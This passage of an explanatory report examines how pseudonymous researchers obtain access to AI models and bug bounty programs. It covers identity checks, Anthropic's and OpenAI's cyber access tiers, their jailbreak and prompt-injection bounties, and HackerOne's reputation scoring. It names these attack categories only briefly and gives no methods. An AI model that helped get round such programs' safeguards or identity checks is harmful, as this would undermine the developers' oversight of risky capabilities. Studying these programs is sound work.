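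janus reported that the model was much more intelligent than its predecessors and far more sensitive to flaws in a prompt. Without the outputs, readers had to take most of this on trust. One observation should interest anyone who writes under a handle. After a few carefully written paragraphs, the model could often infer a good deal about the person writing, which janus calls "truesight". With less text it fell back on stereotypes, for example by assuming a more traditional education. A researcher can withhold a passport and still reveal a lot through prose.

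A legal name didn't guarantee lasting access either. In the same discussion, Gwern relays the account of Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 under his own name before its release. Labenz says OpenAI removed him from the testing program after he took his concerns to a member of its board.

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 is more open, because it published an offer to everyone. It first planned to let researchers keep using the model's API through its External Researcher Program, whose staff review each proposed project. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, is keeping it available to all paying users of its website and to API users on request. Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests "liberally". It doesn't say there whether applicants may use a handle, and it doesn't promise the same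 access to other models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies when models retire.

*economics of claude 3 inference* argues that the earlier human review was mainly a way to control costs. It uses 18 months of records from Antra, a heavy user who had exchanged about a billion tokens with Claude models. It roughly estimates that one set of hardware could serve 250 such users if they were active at unrelated times, but only about 25 given shared working hours and bursts of common interest. The post says manual review puts off many independent researchers, and proposes automatic sign-up with a limit of about five requests a minute and a weekly cap on new users. The numbers rest on guesses about Anthropic's hardware, but the proposal seems sensible for people who mainly want to talk to the model, because a rate limit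 works whether or not the user is identified.

janus and Antra Tessera have since founded Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco. Its projects include 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about their own retirement. An institute can sign a contract and hold an account in its own name, so its founders can stay pseudonymous in public while a developer deals with a legal entity. Anima doesn't state what arrangements, if any, it has with Anthropic.

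### What forum standing measures

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't ask contributors for a legal name. LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down, and an author's karma is roughly the running total of those votes. Users with more karma can cast stronger votes. The Alignment Forum has a smaller, selected membership and keeps its own scores, which are closer to the opinion of people who work on alignment. In an annual review, users vote on which posts from a past year have held up.

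*The void* has 425 points on LessWrong and 102 on the Alignment Forum, where a forecast at one point put its chance of reaching the top fifty in the review for 2025 at 22%. In the comments, janus's reply had 65 points, evhub's 23 and Marks's 14. Voters evidently didn't mind that janus used a pseudonym or that the other two worked at Anthropic.

nostalgebraist has 9,146 karma, which is good evidence that many readers have valued the work. It isn't a measure of accuracy, and voters don't automatically withdraw their points when somebody finds an error. The review is better in this respect because it gives errors time to surface. Like a Signal score on HackerOne, neither shows how someone would behave with a dangerous model.

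Karma is also tied to an account, which its owner can lose. nostalgebraist writes in their profile that they once posted as nostalgebraist2point0 and later got the old account back. They also write that they have signed no agreements whose existence they must keep secret. Readers can't verify this, but a false statement would risk a reputation built over years.

### How typical are they?

We know about nostalgebraist, janus and Gwern because their work attracted attention. Many other people have posted theories about language models under pseudonyms, and most of those theories have probably led to nothing useful. A developer therefore can't infer much from these three about an unknown pseudonymous applicant.

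It would be unwise to judge unknown applicants by the record of famous researchers, whether the applicants use pseudonyms or legal names. Comparing ordinary pseudonymous applicants with ordinary named ones would be more useful, but developers don't seem to have published the numbers for it.

The objection applies less to the logit lens. No developer selected nostalgebraist as promising, because anyone could download the weights. Open access let an outsider do the work before earning a reputation. A developer that grants access only to people with a track record will mostly hear from those who built one on models that were easier to get.

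Success stories also leave out research that was never done. Gwern happened to mention his abandoned poetry experiment in a comment, but there is usually no record when a less prominent researcher gives up at an application form. Developers could publish how many people apply under a handle, how many they accept and how many later break the rules, without naming anyone.

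## What do AI developers require from individuals who ask for special access?

Anthropic and OpenAI both let individuals apply for access to models that refuse less security work, and both require a government ID. Neither company states a policy on pseudonyms in its terms for these programs or for its bug bounties, so applicants who use a handle have to infer from the other rules who will learn their real name. Google's, Meta's and xAI's terms for outside researchers may differ.

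### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic seems to have opened this program to individuals fairly recently. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) describes the members as organizations. At the start of September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised "vetted individuals and organizations" Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the public model Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards. Only a set of US organizations had it at the time. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers, and individuals can apply for the lowest.

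That tier, Defense Access, covers jobs such as analyzing malware, responding to an intrusion and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorized break-ins and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access extends to high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Only organizations can apply for Red Team or Specialized Access.

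All three tiers include the Mythos models, so a bug hunter on a personal plan can use the same model as a bank's attack team, but with more safeguards left on. She needs a paid plan, and Mythos costs extra on the cheapest one. The program relaxes only Claude's cyber safeguards, so Claude's limits on biology research stay in place.

Anthropic retains members' data to monitor for misuse. It exempts some organizations but mentions no exemption for individuals. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

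Independent bug bounty work counts as internal use, which every tier allows, as long as the hunter follows the bounty program's rules and isn't working for a client. Work for customers needs separate approval, so a hunter who also does freelance testing can't simply use her Defense Access for it. Anthropic evidently expects firms to apply for this approval, because it asks applicants for the name and title of a company officer.

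Anthropic also expects members to log in with more than a password and to replace their API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop allowing long-lived keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. It words these rules as promises by an organization, so it isn't clear how they apply to an individual.

### The bug hunter applies to Anthropic

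A bug hunter who has filed reports under one handle for eight years might want Claude to help confirm that a flaw is real. Anthropic lists that kind of work under Defense Access.

She first has to decide which account to apply from. Anthropic doesn't let users change an account's email address, and approval for one account doesn't carry over to another. If she has taken part in Anthropic's security bounty, she may already have an account linked to her handle, because Anthropic requires participants to register with their HackerOne email alias. Applying from that account would connect her handle to her passport before she had offered any evidence. A separate account under a private email address would avoid this.

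In the application portal, she chooses to verify as an individual and shows her passport and possibly her face to Persona, the vendor that runs the check. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs on a phone. It says it shares verification data only with its fraud prevention partners or when a valid legal process requires it. Persona and Anthropic can now both see her legal name, and Anthropic knows she wants fewer cyber restrictions, but neither needs to know her handle yet.

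Next, she describes her security work and accepts the terms. Apart from the account-security rules, Anthropic lists only those two steps and the identity check for an individual seeking Defense Access. Its advice about public bounty profiles and matching names is in a separate passage on evidence that speeds up a review. Under these requirements, she could apply under her legal name and never mention her handle. But she would look like someone with no record, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how such applicants fare.

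If she wants her record to count, she needs a public profile under the name that Anthropic is verifying. She could meet that requirement by putting her legal name on the profile, but that would reveal her identity to everyone, including companies that know her only by her handle.

She could instead leave the profile alone and explain in her application that it belongs to her, so that only Anthropic learns the connection. Anthropic doesn't say whether its reviewers accept such an explanation, or describe a way for her to prove that she controls the profile, such as posting a code there. A screenshot of her logged-in account may not help, since Anthropic warns that screenshots usually aren't enough.

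Explaining in the application that the handle is hers seems worth trying if a pseudonymous researcher only wants to stay unnamed in public. It is a worse idea if she also wants to hide the connection from Anthropic, because she can't edit or cancel the application after submitting it. If Anthropic turns her down, she can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will already know the handle is hers.

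Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. On a personal plan, the new access turns on automatically and covers only the applicant.

A bug hunter who leaves out her handle could still reveal it through her prompts, because Anthropic retains data from people in the program. Suppose she discusses an unpublished flaw with Claude, and a software company later credits her by her handle for reporting the same flaw. Someone with access to the conversation could then link the handle to her. There's no sign that Anthropic does this.

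### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began earlier, on 5 February 2026, when its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot described as "an identity and trust-based framework". In April, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies as participants, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike, as well as two government institutes that test AI models, one in the US and one in the UK. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. The first recipients it named were security firms.

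OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models specialized for security and covers penetration testing and exploit development. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval, and one of its models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another.

With Blue trusted access, an individual gets fewer refusals on some OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. OpenAI says it is working on extending the reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Blue currently excludes most of OpenAI's newer models, whereas Anthropic includes Mythos even in its lowest tier.

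Individuals can't apply for OpenAI's Red tier. OpenAI says the tier is currently available only to approved businesses, though some individuals may have access as an exception. It doesn't explain who they are or how they got access. The exceptions may date from February, when OpenAI let security researchers express interest in an invitation-only program with more permissive models, but this is a guess.

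### The bug hunter applies to OpenAI

OpenAI requires an applicant to secure her account before it checks her passport. She needs a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces passwords with stronger ways to log in. She must register two sign-in methods, including at least one physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard. A passkey stored on her phone doesn't count as a physical key. OpenAI says the key must also send it signed information about the key's model during registration.

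If she loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys while the setting is on, she may lose the account permanently. OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the protection to let her back in.

OpenAI repeatedly postponed its account security deadline for existing members. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) set a deadline of 1 June for individuals who used its most permissive models. OpenAI later told individual Daybreak users to have a physical key by 1 September, then changed the deadline to 1 October. From the start, organizations had the easier option of attesting that their own login system resists phishing.

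Once the account qualifies, the researcher verifies her identity. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI uses Persona, the same vendor as Anthropic. If she applies to both companies, Persona handles her document twice, so she reveals her identity to fewer parties than she might think. Persona could also tell that she asked both companies for special access, though Anthropic says its partners can use her data only for verification and fraud prevention.

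An applicant must be at least 18 and live in a region where Daybreak is available. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* limits each person to verifying one account or organization and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access. A researcher who keeps one account under her handle and another for her private life therefore has to choose which one to verify.

OpenAI's setup steps for individuals include no request for a bounty profile and no rule about matching names on evidence. OpenAI does say that a reviewer may ask about an applicant's security capabilities, and that it considers her ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Her bounty record could plausibly help there, but she has no documented way to submit it. She can therefore probably keep her handle from OpenAI, but she would get no credit for that record.

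Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports having had trusted access since mid-April with a work email address that didn't qualify for Advanced Account Security. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal address. The user opened a new account and completed the Persona check, but then saw a message that the identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible. If the user had already shown an ID for the old account, the rule of one account per person might explain the rejection. This is one person's account, and the user couldn't tell from the message which reason applied.

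OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that it removed access from some individual Blue accounts after its own technical error. It apologized and told those users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Anthropic's stated policy on failed ID checks is more accommodating, since users who run out of attempts can contact the company through a form.

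The hunter can also lose access to Daybreak later without breaking any rule about security research. OpenAI can withdraw its approval if she turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her only qualifying key. To regain access, she then has to fix the account, verify her identity again and wait for another review.

### What stays closed to her

Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's upper tiers or for Daybreak Red. This rules out a pseudonymous researcher even if she tells both companies her legal name, her handle and everything she has reported. It also rules out a researcher who has worked under her full name for eight years.

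The restriction affects ordinary bounty work. Companies that pay for reports often want a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw can do harm, and Anthropic itself requires a working one from people who report flaws in its systems. OpenAI puts developing proof-of-concept exploits under Red, so she can't count on its models for that step. Anthropic's position is less clear, because Defense Access includes validating a vulnerability, Red Team Access includes developing exploits, and a proof of concept could reasonably fall under either.

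She could form a company and apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access as a testing firm, but her eight years of credits under her handle in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, wouldn't count. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit only if it is in the firm's own name. Without one, a recognized accreditation or one of two industry listings, the firm would need a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with certifications in offensive security, along with other evidence, so she couldn't qualify this way while working alone.

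A pseudonymous researcher who works through a company could credit her next discovery to it, which would give her the kind of evidence Anthropic asks for. She would also need an Enterprise or API account, devices that the company controls, and background checks. Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval. One new credit under the company's name could help her more than dozens of old ones under her handle. This seems odd, but Anthropic may find it easier to check who is behind a company.

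### Bounties for jailbreaks and other flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders to attack their models and products. Some of these programs grant special access, and participants can generally use a handle more freely than in the cyber programs.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of dangerous questions about biology. Applicants fill in a form, and those accepted get an invitation through HackerOne. They then create a Claude account with their HackerOne email alias and receive free access to a version of the model for testing.

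Anthropic's first program of this kind, announced in its *Model safety bug bounty*, was initially invitation-only. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in which the company offered up to $25,000. Anyone can now apply, though Anthropic still chooses whom to admit.

Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic doesn't say whether they can sign it under a handle, and the published terms don't list the application form's questions. The agreement treats participants' identities as confidential, so they may not disclose one another's. A jailbreaker may announce her own participation, so she could do that under her handle without giving her legal name.

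The terms on publication are much stricter. Participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after it has been fixed, while Anthropic may store and publish their submissions indefinitely. Pliny the Liberator, who quit Anthropic's public challenge over unreleased data, might be able to keep his pseudonym in this program, but he would presumably object to most of its other terms.

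Anthropic runs a separate bounty for security flaws in its infrastructure and code, under a policy dated 7 May 2026. It asks testers to include their HackerOne handle in the requests they send to its systems, and recognizes them by that handle. It promises to protect researchers' names and contact details unless the law requires disclosure, and to credit researchers publicly only with their permission.

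That policy also contains a safe harbor, in which Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules. Anthropic doesn't promise to leave the researcher's account open, a significant omission for people who depend on access to Claude.

Anthropic's policy excludes researchers who are on a sanctions list or live in a country under US sanctions. A handle doesn't reveal either fact, so someone has to know more about the researcher to enforce the rule. Anthropic may be leaving this check to HackerOne or whoever makes the payment, but this isn't in its policy.

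This second bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks. People who find one can email Anthropic, which asks only for enough detail to reproduce it. Someone using a throwaway address could report one and remain anonymous to everyone, including Anthropic, although Anthropic mentions no reward.

OpenAI has a comparable pair of programs. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into a permanent private program and raised the top award, for a universal jailbreak, from $25,000 to $50,000. GPT-5.6 has been the only model in scope since testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, unless OpenAI has privately told participants about another change. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

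OpenAI doesn't specify that the name must be a legal one, but it still may not accept a pseudonym, since it probably wants to know whom it could sue if someone broke the agreement. The request for an affiliation could be just as awkward for an amateur, who may be able to write "independent". OpenAI doesn't say how it judges applicants without an employer.

The other program is a public Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March. It covers attacks in which outside text takes control of an AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak a user's data. The attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI will also consider reports of ways to get around its account bans. It set no identity requirement in the launch announcement, but a bounty platform can require ID under its own rules. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI directs people interested in them to its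 private campaigns.

### Access for biologists

Individual biologists have fewer published routes to special access than bug hunters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development. Anthropic built the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. The company said it would expand access to the wider life sciences community, but its announcement included no criteria for individuals and no details of the identity check they would face.

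OpenAI is more restrictive. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI looks at signs of good governance and biosafety before it grants access. An independent biologist doesn't qualify, whether she uses her legal name or a pseudonym. A biologist whose university takes part may be able to publish under a pseudonym, but OpenAI's agreement would be with the university.

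### ID checks without special access

Some researchers have to show an ID even though they haven't requested special access. Anthropic may ask users for ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine platform integrity checks. It doesn't list the capabilities, so a researcher who has used Claude under a pseudonym for a year can't tell in advance whether they will be asked.

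OpenAI introduced a similar check for API customers in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organizations would need to verify a government ID to unlock advanced models. OpenAI uses "organization" to mean an API account, which can belong to one person. The ID must be an original document with a full name, date of birth and photo. People who fail the check keep the access they already had.

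Much of janus's work depended on GPT-3's API. Someone doing similar research today might have to submit a passport to OpenAI to use its latest models, even if they didn't ask for any safeguards to be relaxed. They could still publish under a handle, but OpenAI would know which customer account had run the experiments.

### The programs compared

In this table, "developer" means Anthropic or OpenAI, and the fourth column is about the public only.

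| Program | Who may apply | What the developer learns | Can the handle stay separate from the legal name in public? | What a track record buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Legal name and a description of the work; the handle if she submits her profile | Yes, unless she puts her legal name on the profile | Possibly a quicker review |
| Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized Access | Organizations | The company's identity, its testing team and its evidence | Probably, if the company allows it | Evidence that helps a company qualify |
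| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults with a paid plan in supported regions; organizations | An individual's legal name, account-security details and device signals | Yes | OpenAI doesn't say |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses, with some individual exceptions | The company's identity, plus stronger verification | Probably, if the company allows it | OpenAI doesn't say |
| Anthropic, jailbreak bounty | Anyone, but Anthropic selects | The HackerOne alias and the answers on the form | Probably | Perhaps a better chance of selection |
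| Anthropic, security bounty | Researchers not subject to sanctions | The HackerOne handle | Yes | No record required |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | ChatGPT users, but OpenAI selects | Name, affiliation and experience | Probably | Perhaps a better chance of selection |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | The public | OpenAI's announcement doesn't say | Probably | No stated benefit |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Professionals, with enrollment still limited | Not published | Unknown | Not published |
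| OpenAI, life sciences | Institutions with service agreements | The institution's safety arrangements | Depends on the institution | No route for an individual |
| OpenAI, API verification | Individuals and organizations | Legal name and date of birth | Yes | Nothing |

The companies document who may apply and most of what they ask for. The answers about handles are inferences from those rules. A "yes" means only that nothing in the process requires the researcher to publish her legal name. The company may not have promised to keep the link between her name and her handle secret. Anthropic does promise to protect researchers' names in its security bounty and to limit who sees the data from its ID checks.

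The last column is the least certain because neither company explains how it weighs an individual's record. Anthropic tells companies in some detail which certifications, credits and reports it accepts, but it tells individuals only how to present their evidence, not how much would be enough. Under the published rules, eight years of good reports could get an individual a faster answer, but a complete beginner with a passport can submit the same application.

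## How do security bug bounty platforms handle pseudonyms?

Bug bounty hunters have competed under handles on HackerOne for more than a decade. A good record under a handle gets them into private programs. Until 2026, most of them could file a report without showing identification.

### The older arrangement

A bug bounty hunter needed only a username, a password and an email address to open a HackerOne account. In its privacy policy, HackerOne (2025) describes a real name as an optional part of a member's profile. Hunters who sent good reports earned higher scores and became eligible for private invitations, while HackerOne limited how many reports a hunter could send if they were bad.

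HackerOne checked identities when it paid people. Once a hacker submitted a tax form to collect a reward, a vendor compared her face with her identity document, and HackerOne screened her for sanctions. It also checked people who wanted to do sensitive work. HackerOne (2020) said it could offer customers ID and background checks, custom contract terms, and a private network connection on which it monitored hackers' activity. HackerOne's sign-up guide from December 2024 still stated that some programs required a verified identity, which implies that the others didn't.

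The old identity checks applied to hunters who filed a tax form to get paid or were invited to do sensitive work. Worthless reports earn neither payment nor invitations, so the checks missed the people who sent them, and these people later became the problem.

### How HackerOne scores a record

Bad reports were common long before AI could write them. *Introducing Reputation* reported that, on average, only 19% of the reports HackerOne's programs received were valid, and that Facebook was getting more than 20 invalid reports for every valid one. HackerOne introduced its reputation score in October 2014 to help companies tell good researchers from bad ones. It later added two more scores, signal and impact, because a high reputation sometimes reflected the quantity of someone's reports rather than their quality (*Expanding Reputation*).

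Every account starts with a reputation of 100. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists how many points a hacker gains or loses when a report is closed:

| Outcome of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged (provisionally accepted) or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that wasn't yet public | +2 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report that was already public | −5 |
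| Spam | −10 |

A bounty earns extra points based on how it compares with the program's usual payments. It earns 50 points if it is at least one standard deviation above the program's mean, 25 if it is above the mean by less than that, 15 if it is at the mean or up to one standard deviation below, and 10 if it is lower still. A $500 bounty from a program that usually pays little can therefore earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays much more. Each of a program's first ten bounties earns 10 points, which HackerOne later recalculates.

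The three scores are:

- Reputation = 100 + report points + bounty points, with a minimum of 0
- Signal = report points ÷ number of reports that count
- Impact = bounty points ÷ number of bounties that count

According to HackerOne's *Signal & Impact*, a hacker needs more than three closed reports to have a signal score and more than three bounties to have an impact score. Signal runs from −10, if every report is spam, to 7, if every report is valid. It leaves out duplicates, informative reports and reports that the hacker closed herself. Impact runs from 0 to 50.

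Suppose companies resolve six of a hunter's first ten reports. Of the other four, two are not applicable, one is informative and one duplicates an earlier report of a flaw that wasn't yet public. Four of the six resolved reports earn bounties, worth 50, 25, 15 and 10 points.

- Signal = (6 × 7 − 2 × 5) ÷ 8 = 4.0
- Impact = (50 + 25 + 15 + 10) ÷ 4 = 25
- Reputation = 100 + 42 − 10 + 2 + 100 = 234

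Suppose she had sent 20 inapplicable reports instead of two. Her impact would still be 25. Her reputation would be 144, which is more than she started with, even though most of her reports were useless. Her signal would fall to (42 − 100) ÷ 26, or about −2.2.

Calculating signal doesn't require a researcher's legal name. The score is easier to interpret as a success rate. If a share *v* of the reports that count are valid and the rest are not applicable, signal equals 7*v* − 5(1 − *v*), or 12*v* − 5. A signal of 0 means that about 42% of those reports were valid, a signal of 1 means half, and a signal of 4 means three quarters.

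### Why a handle's record wasn't enough

Programs can require a minimum signal, anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, for researchers to submit freely. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes 0.0 as the long-standing default for most programs. Only a minority of active researchers would meet a threshold above 3.0.

These thresholds use only signal from the last 365 days. A hunter who takes a year off after eight good years would return with no recent record, and a program with a threshold might treat her much like a beginner.

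Hackers below a program's threshold get three trial reports in total to use across all the programs they don't qualify for. If a company accepts any of their reports, their allowance goes back to three. If they use all three without success, they have to wait 90 days.

Before HackerOne checked IDs, someone could apparently avoid the wait by opening another account. The careless hunter with a signal of −2.2 would also have been better off with a new account, because it would have no signal. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many accounts to escape limits, bans or a bad record. A good hunter has reason to keep her handle, because she would lose her score and invitations without it. Bad scores do much less to deter people who can replace a handle in a few minutes.

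### What changed in 2026

Lee (2026), who runs operations at HackerOne, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the surge in AI-assisted reports began in February. Lee says more advanced models and tools caused report volume across the industry to more than double. Public programs were affected more than private ones. Programs that covered open-source code received even more reports, partly because many people ran AI scanners on the same code and submitted the same findings.

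Bugcrowd was the first of the two to require ID. In May it began checking the ID of everyone who wanted to submit to its managed bug bounty programs, both public and private, except for a category called on-demand programs. Bugcrowd said that some people were switching accounts to avoid penalties and spreading their submissions across several accounts at once.

Bugcrowd also said that people were trying to use its feedback to train AI systems. Someone could generate hundreds of reports, see which ones Bugcrowd's staff accepted, and train a model on those decisions without paying Bugcrowd for the reviews. Checking IDs doesn't prevent this, but it makes it harder for one person to do it through many accounts.

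Bugcrowd bans accounts that farm submissions or send at least ten invalid reports. It also limits how many reports a poorly performing account can have open at once. The ID check makes these penalties harder to escape, since Bugcrowd automatically blocks any ID already linked to another account, including a banned one. Anyone who submits a report, even an unpaid one, must also pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to show that the user is human.

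HackerOne's change came a little later and was broader, covering all its bug bounty programs. Lee says only that it happened between July and September. Cyber Security News reports that HackerOne wanted to reduce poor reports, handle good ones faster, and keep researchers' reputations attached to verified identities. HackerOne chose to add the check, which payment regulations didn't require.

Both platforms left vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs), which usually don't pay, open to people without ID. On HackerOne, an accepted VDP report also restores a hunter's three trial reports, though reports to VDPs in the Essential class earn no reputation. Unverified hunters can therefore still demonstrate their skill but can't get paid for it.

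### Have the ID checks worked?

HackerOne's figures aren't enough to answer this. In a November update, Lee says the ratio of good reports to noise is improving but doesn't give the ratio. HackerOne received a record number of reports in the third quarter, up 130% from a year earlier and 22% from the second quarter. September set a monthly record, and October was only slightly lower.

The total number of reports still grew after the ID check was introduced. This may mean that most of the flood didn't come from people with multiple accounts, but the total might have grown even faster without the check. The figures also seem to cover the whole platform, including VDPs, so some people may have moved their reports to programs that don't check ID. Lee doesn't give separate numbers.

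At about the same time, HackerOne also asked programs to review their signal thresholds, hired more staff, and began using AI agents to close obvious duplicates, spam and other clear-cut reports. These agents now process close to half of all reports, which suggests that a large share of submissions still isn't useful. In October, HackerOne moved about 2.4 times as many reports towards a verdict as it had a year earlier, and it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Those results are good for hunters, but the extra staff and automation could explain them without the ID check.

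This isn't surprising, because an ID check can stop someone from running many accounts but not from sending bad reports under their real name. It wouldn't screen out the many researchers who, Lee wrote in May, hadn't realised how much work their submissions were causing and changed their behavior once they understood.

There is even less evidence about how hunters reacted. Lee says that researchers "adapted to new requirements" and spoke up when they disagreed with decisions. That account comes from the company that imposed the requirements, and it doesn't include the number of people who left, failed the check or never tried it. Those who refused on principle would be hard to count in any case, since their accounts would look like any other inactive ones.

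Experienced hunters had a different complaint. Bugcrowd quotes one who had been submitting for almost ten years and objected that the platforms buried his reports among AI-written ones. Bugcrowd responded with a faster queue for researchers whose reports are consistently accurate. These researchers also get a profile badge and priority for invite-only programs. Bugcrowd doesn't publish the exact threshold for qualifying, perhaps to make it harder to game. After it began checking IDs, Bugcrowd still needed researchers' track records to decide whose reports to read first.

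### Who learns what at HackerOne

HackerOne keeps a hacker's legal name from the companies she reports to, but it holds a lot of personal data itself. The 2025 version of its privacy policy lists date of birth, nationality, current and previous addresses, a tax or social security number, and an identity document with the hacker's picture. Under that version, HackerOne can keep identity data for up to seven years after its relationship with the hacker ends. In a later version, HackerOne adds face scans and the measurements taken from them, and acknowledges that some of this may legally count as biometric data.

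| Party | What it normally knows about a pseudonymous hunter |
|---|---|
| The public | Her handle, published record and badges |
| Staff of the program | Her handle, her reports and perhaps a forwarding address |
| Veriff, the ID vendor | Her document, her face and details of the device she used |
| Payment companies | Her name and account details |
| HackerOne | All of the above, plus her tax information and real email address |

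HackerOne doesn't show program staff whether a researcher has verified their identity. But researchers must now pass an ID check before submitting to a paid program, so staff can infer that anyone who sends a report to one has passed.

The forwarding address is the hacker's username followed by "@wearehackerone.com", according to HackerOne's *Hacker Email Alias*. A company can use it to send her login details for a test account. She can also use it to create several test accounts on the company's product without creating several HackerOne profiles. The address reveals her username and changes if the username does.

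It isn't clear whether unverified hackers still get an alias. According to the page about aliases, HackerOne creates one for every new account, but according to the newer page about ID checks, hackers become eligible to claim one by passing the check. If the newer page is right, a hacker who reports only to VDPs because she doesn't want to show her passport would also lose the forwarding address, so she couldn't use it to register for Anthropic's security bounty.

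HackerOne promises to keep a hacker's data from customers, but not from governments. Its 2025 policy says that it reports to tax authorities and the police, including in some cases where European law doesn't require it to but it believes in good faith that other laws do. A hacker can therefore hide her name fairly well from the companies she tests, but less reliably from a government.

HackerOne requires companies that hunt for bugs to disclose more about themselves than individuals do. Its *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* require them to identify themselves as commercial, so a team can't present itself as one person. They must also provide details such as their legal name and where they were formed if HackerOne reasonably asks.

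### Who can't pass the check

To pass HackerOne's standard check, a hunter must be at least 18 and have a physical identity document that Veriff supports. HackerOne tells younger people to ask its support staff about alternatives but doesn't say what they are. In its 2025 privacy policy, HackerOne said that skill doesn't depend on age and suggested that a parent could submit a minor's report, although rewards were already limited to adults.

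HackerOne is stricter about documents. A hunter whose document Veriff doesn't support can't verify her identity, however good her record is. HackerOne won't review the document by hand or make an exception, and tells her that Veriff may add support for it later. This rule excludes people based on which government issued their documents, even if they are willing to be identified.

Veriff may reject hunters who use a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address), a private browsing window or a browser extension that blocks scripts. These tools are common in security work, and pseudonymous hunters may use them all day, so they have to turn them off for the few minutes it takes to show their passports.

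HackerOne's verification lasts 12 months, and a researcher must renew it at least a month before her document expires. If she misses the renewal, she can no longer submit to bounty programs and loses her place in any program that requires ID. HackerOne may also ask her to verify again at any time during the year. Bugcrowd says it designed its check to be a one-time process. It allows five attempts before a researcher has to contact support, whereas HackerOne sends researchers to support after two consecutive failures.

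HackerOne may require the check every year because it is worried about people selling or lending verified accounts. It permanently bans anyone who gets a third party to complete the check for them. An annual check seems excessive if the aim is to stop people from running several accounts, since a person's identity doesn't change from year to year.

### HackerOne Clear

HackerOne lets programs that involve sensitive systems recruit from Clear, whose members have passed a criminal background check as well as an ID check.

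HackerOne's current page on ID checks lists the minimum lifetime signal for Clear as 44. This is almost certainly a typo for 4, because the maximum signal is 7 and an older HackerOne page lists 4. Both pages also list a minimum impact of 15, in addition to the $15,000 in lifetime bounties.

The hunter in the earlier example, with a signal of 4.0 and an impact of 25, would meet both score requirements. She would still need the $15,000, and her four bounties might total far less than that.

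People without a HackerOne record can also apply to Clear. The older page invites applications from experienced penetration testers, specialists in hardware or cloud systems, and people with an active government clearance. Applicants who rely on a clearance or job history have to identify themselves from the start, whereas a pseudonymous hunter can earn scores under a handle first and decide later whether joining Clear is worth a background check.

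Some programs also require a hacker to provide further documents proving where she lives or which country's passport she holds. According to HackerOne, some require her to sign an additional agreement. HackerOne's 2025 privacy policy says that the company tells customers only that she has passed the basic checks and doesn't share the data. A bank could therefore give a Clear hacker access to an internal system, knowing that she has no criminal record, without learning her name from HackerOne.

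### Filtering by record at Node.js and GitHub

Programs can screen researchers by their track record instead of checking ID. Node.js began requiring a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0, which means that roughly half of a researcher's counted reports were valid, after it received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. It initially let new researchers keep reporting through HackerOne as usual so they could get started.

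This exception let a hacker whose signal had fallen below 1.0 open a new account and count as a new researcher. On 19 February 2026, Node.js ended the exception and sent newcomers to its chat workspace instead. It didn't give a reason, but the change illustrates the trouble with relying on scores when accounts are free. Node.js couldn't tell promising beginners from people with bad records who had opened new accounts, and the change shut out both groups.

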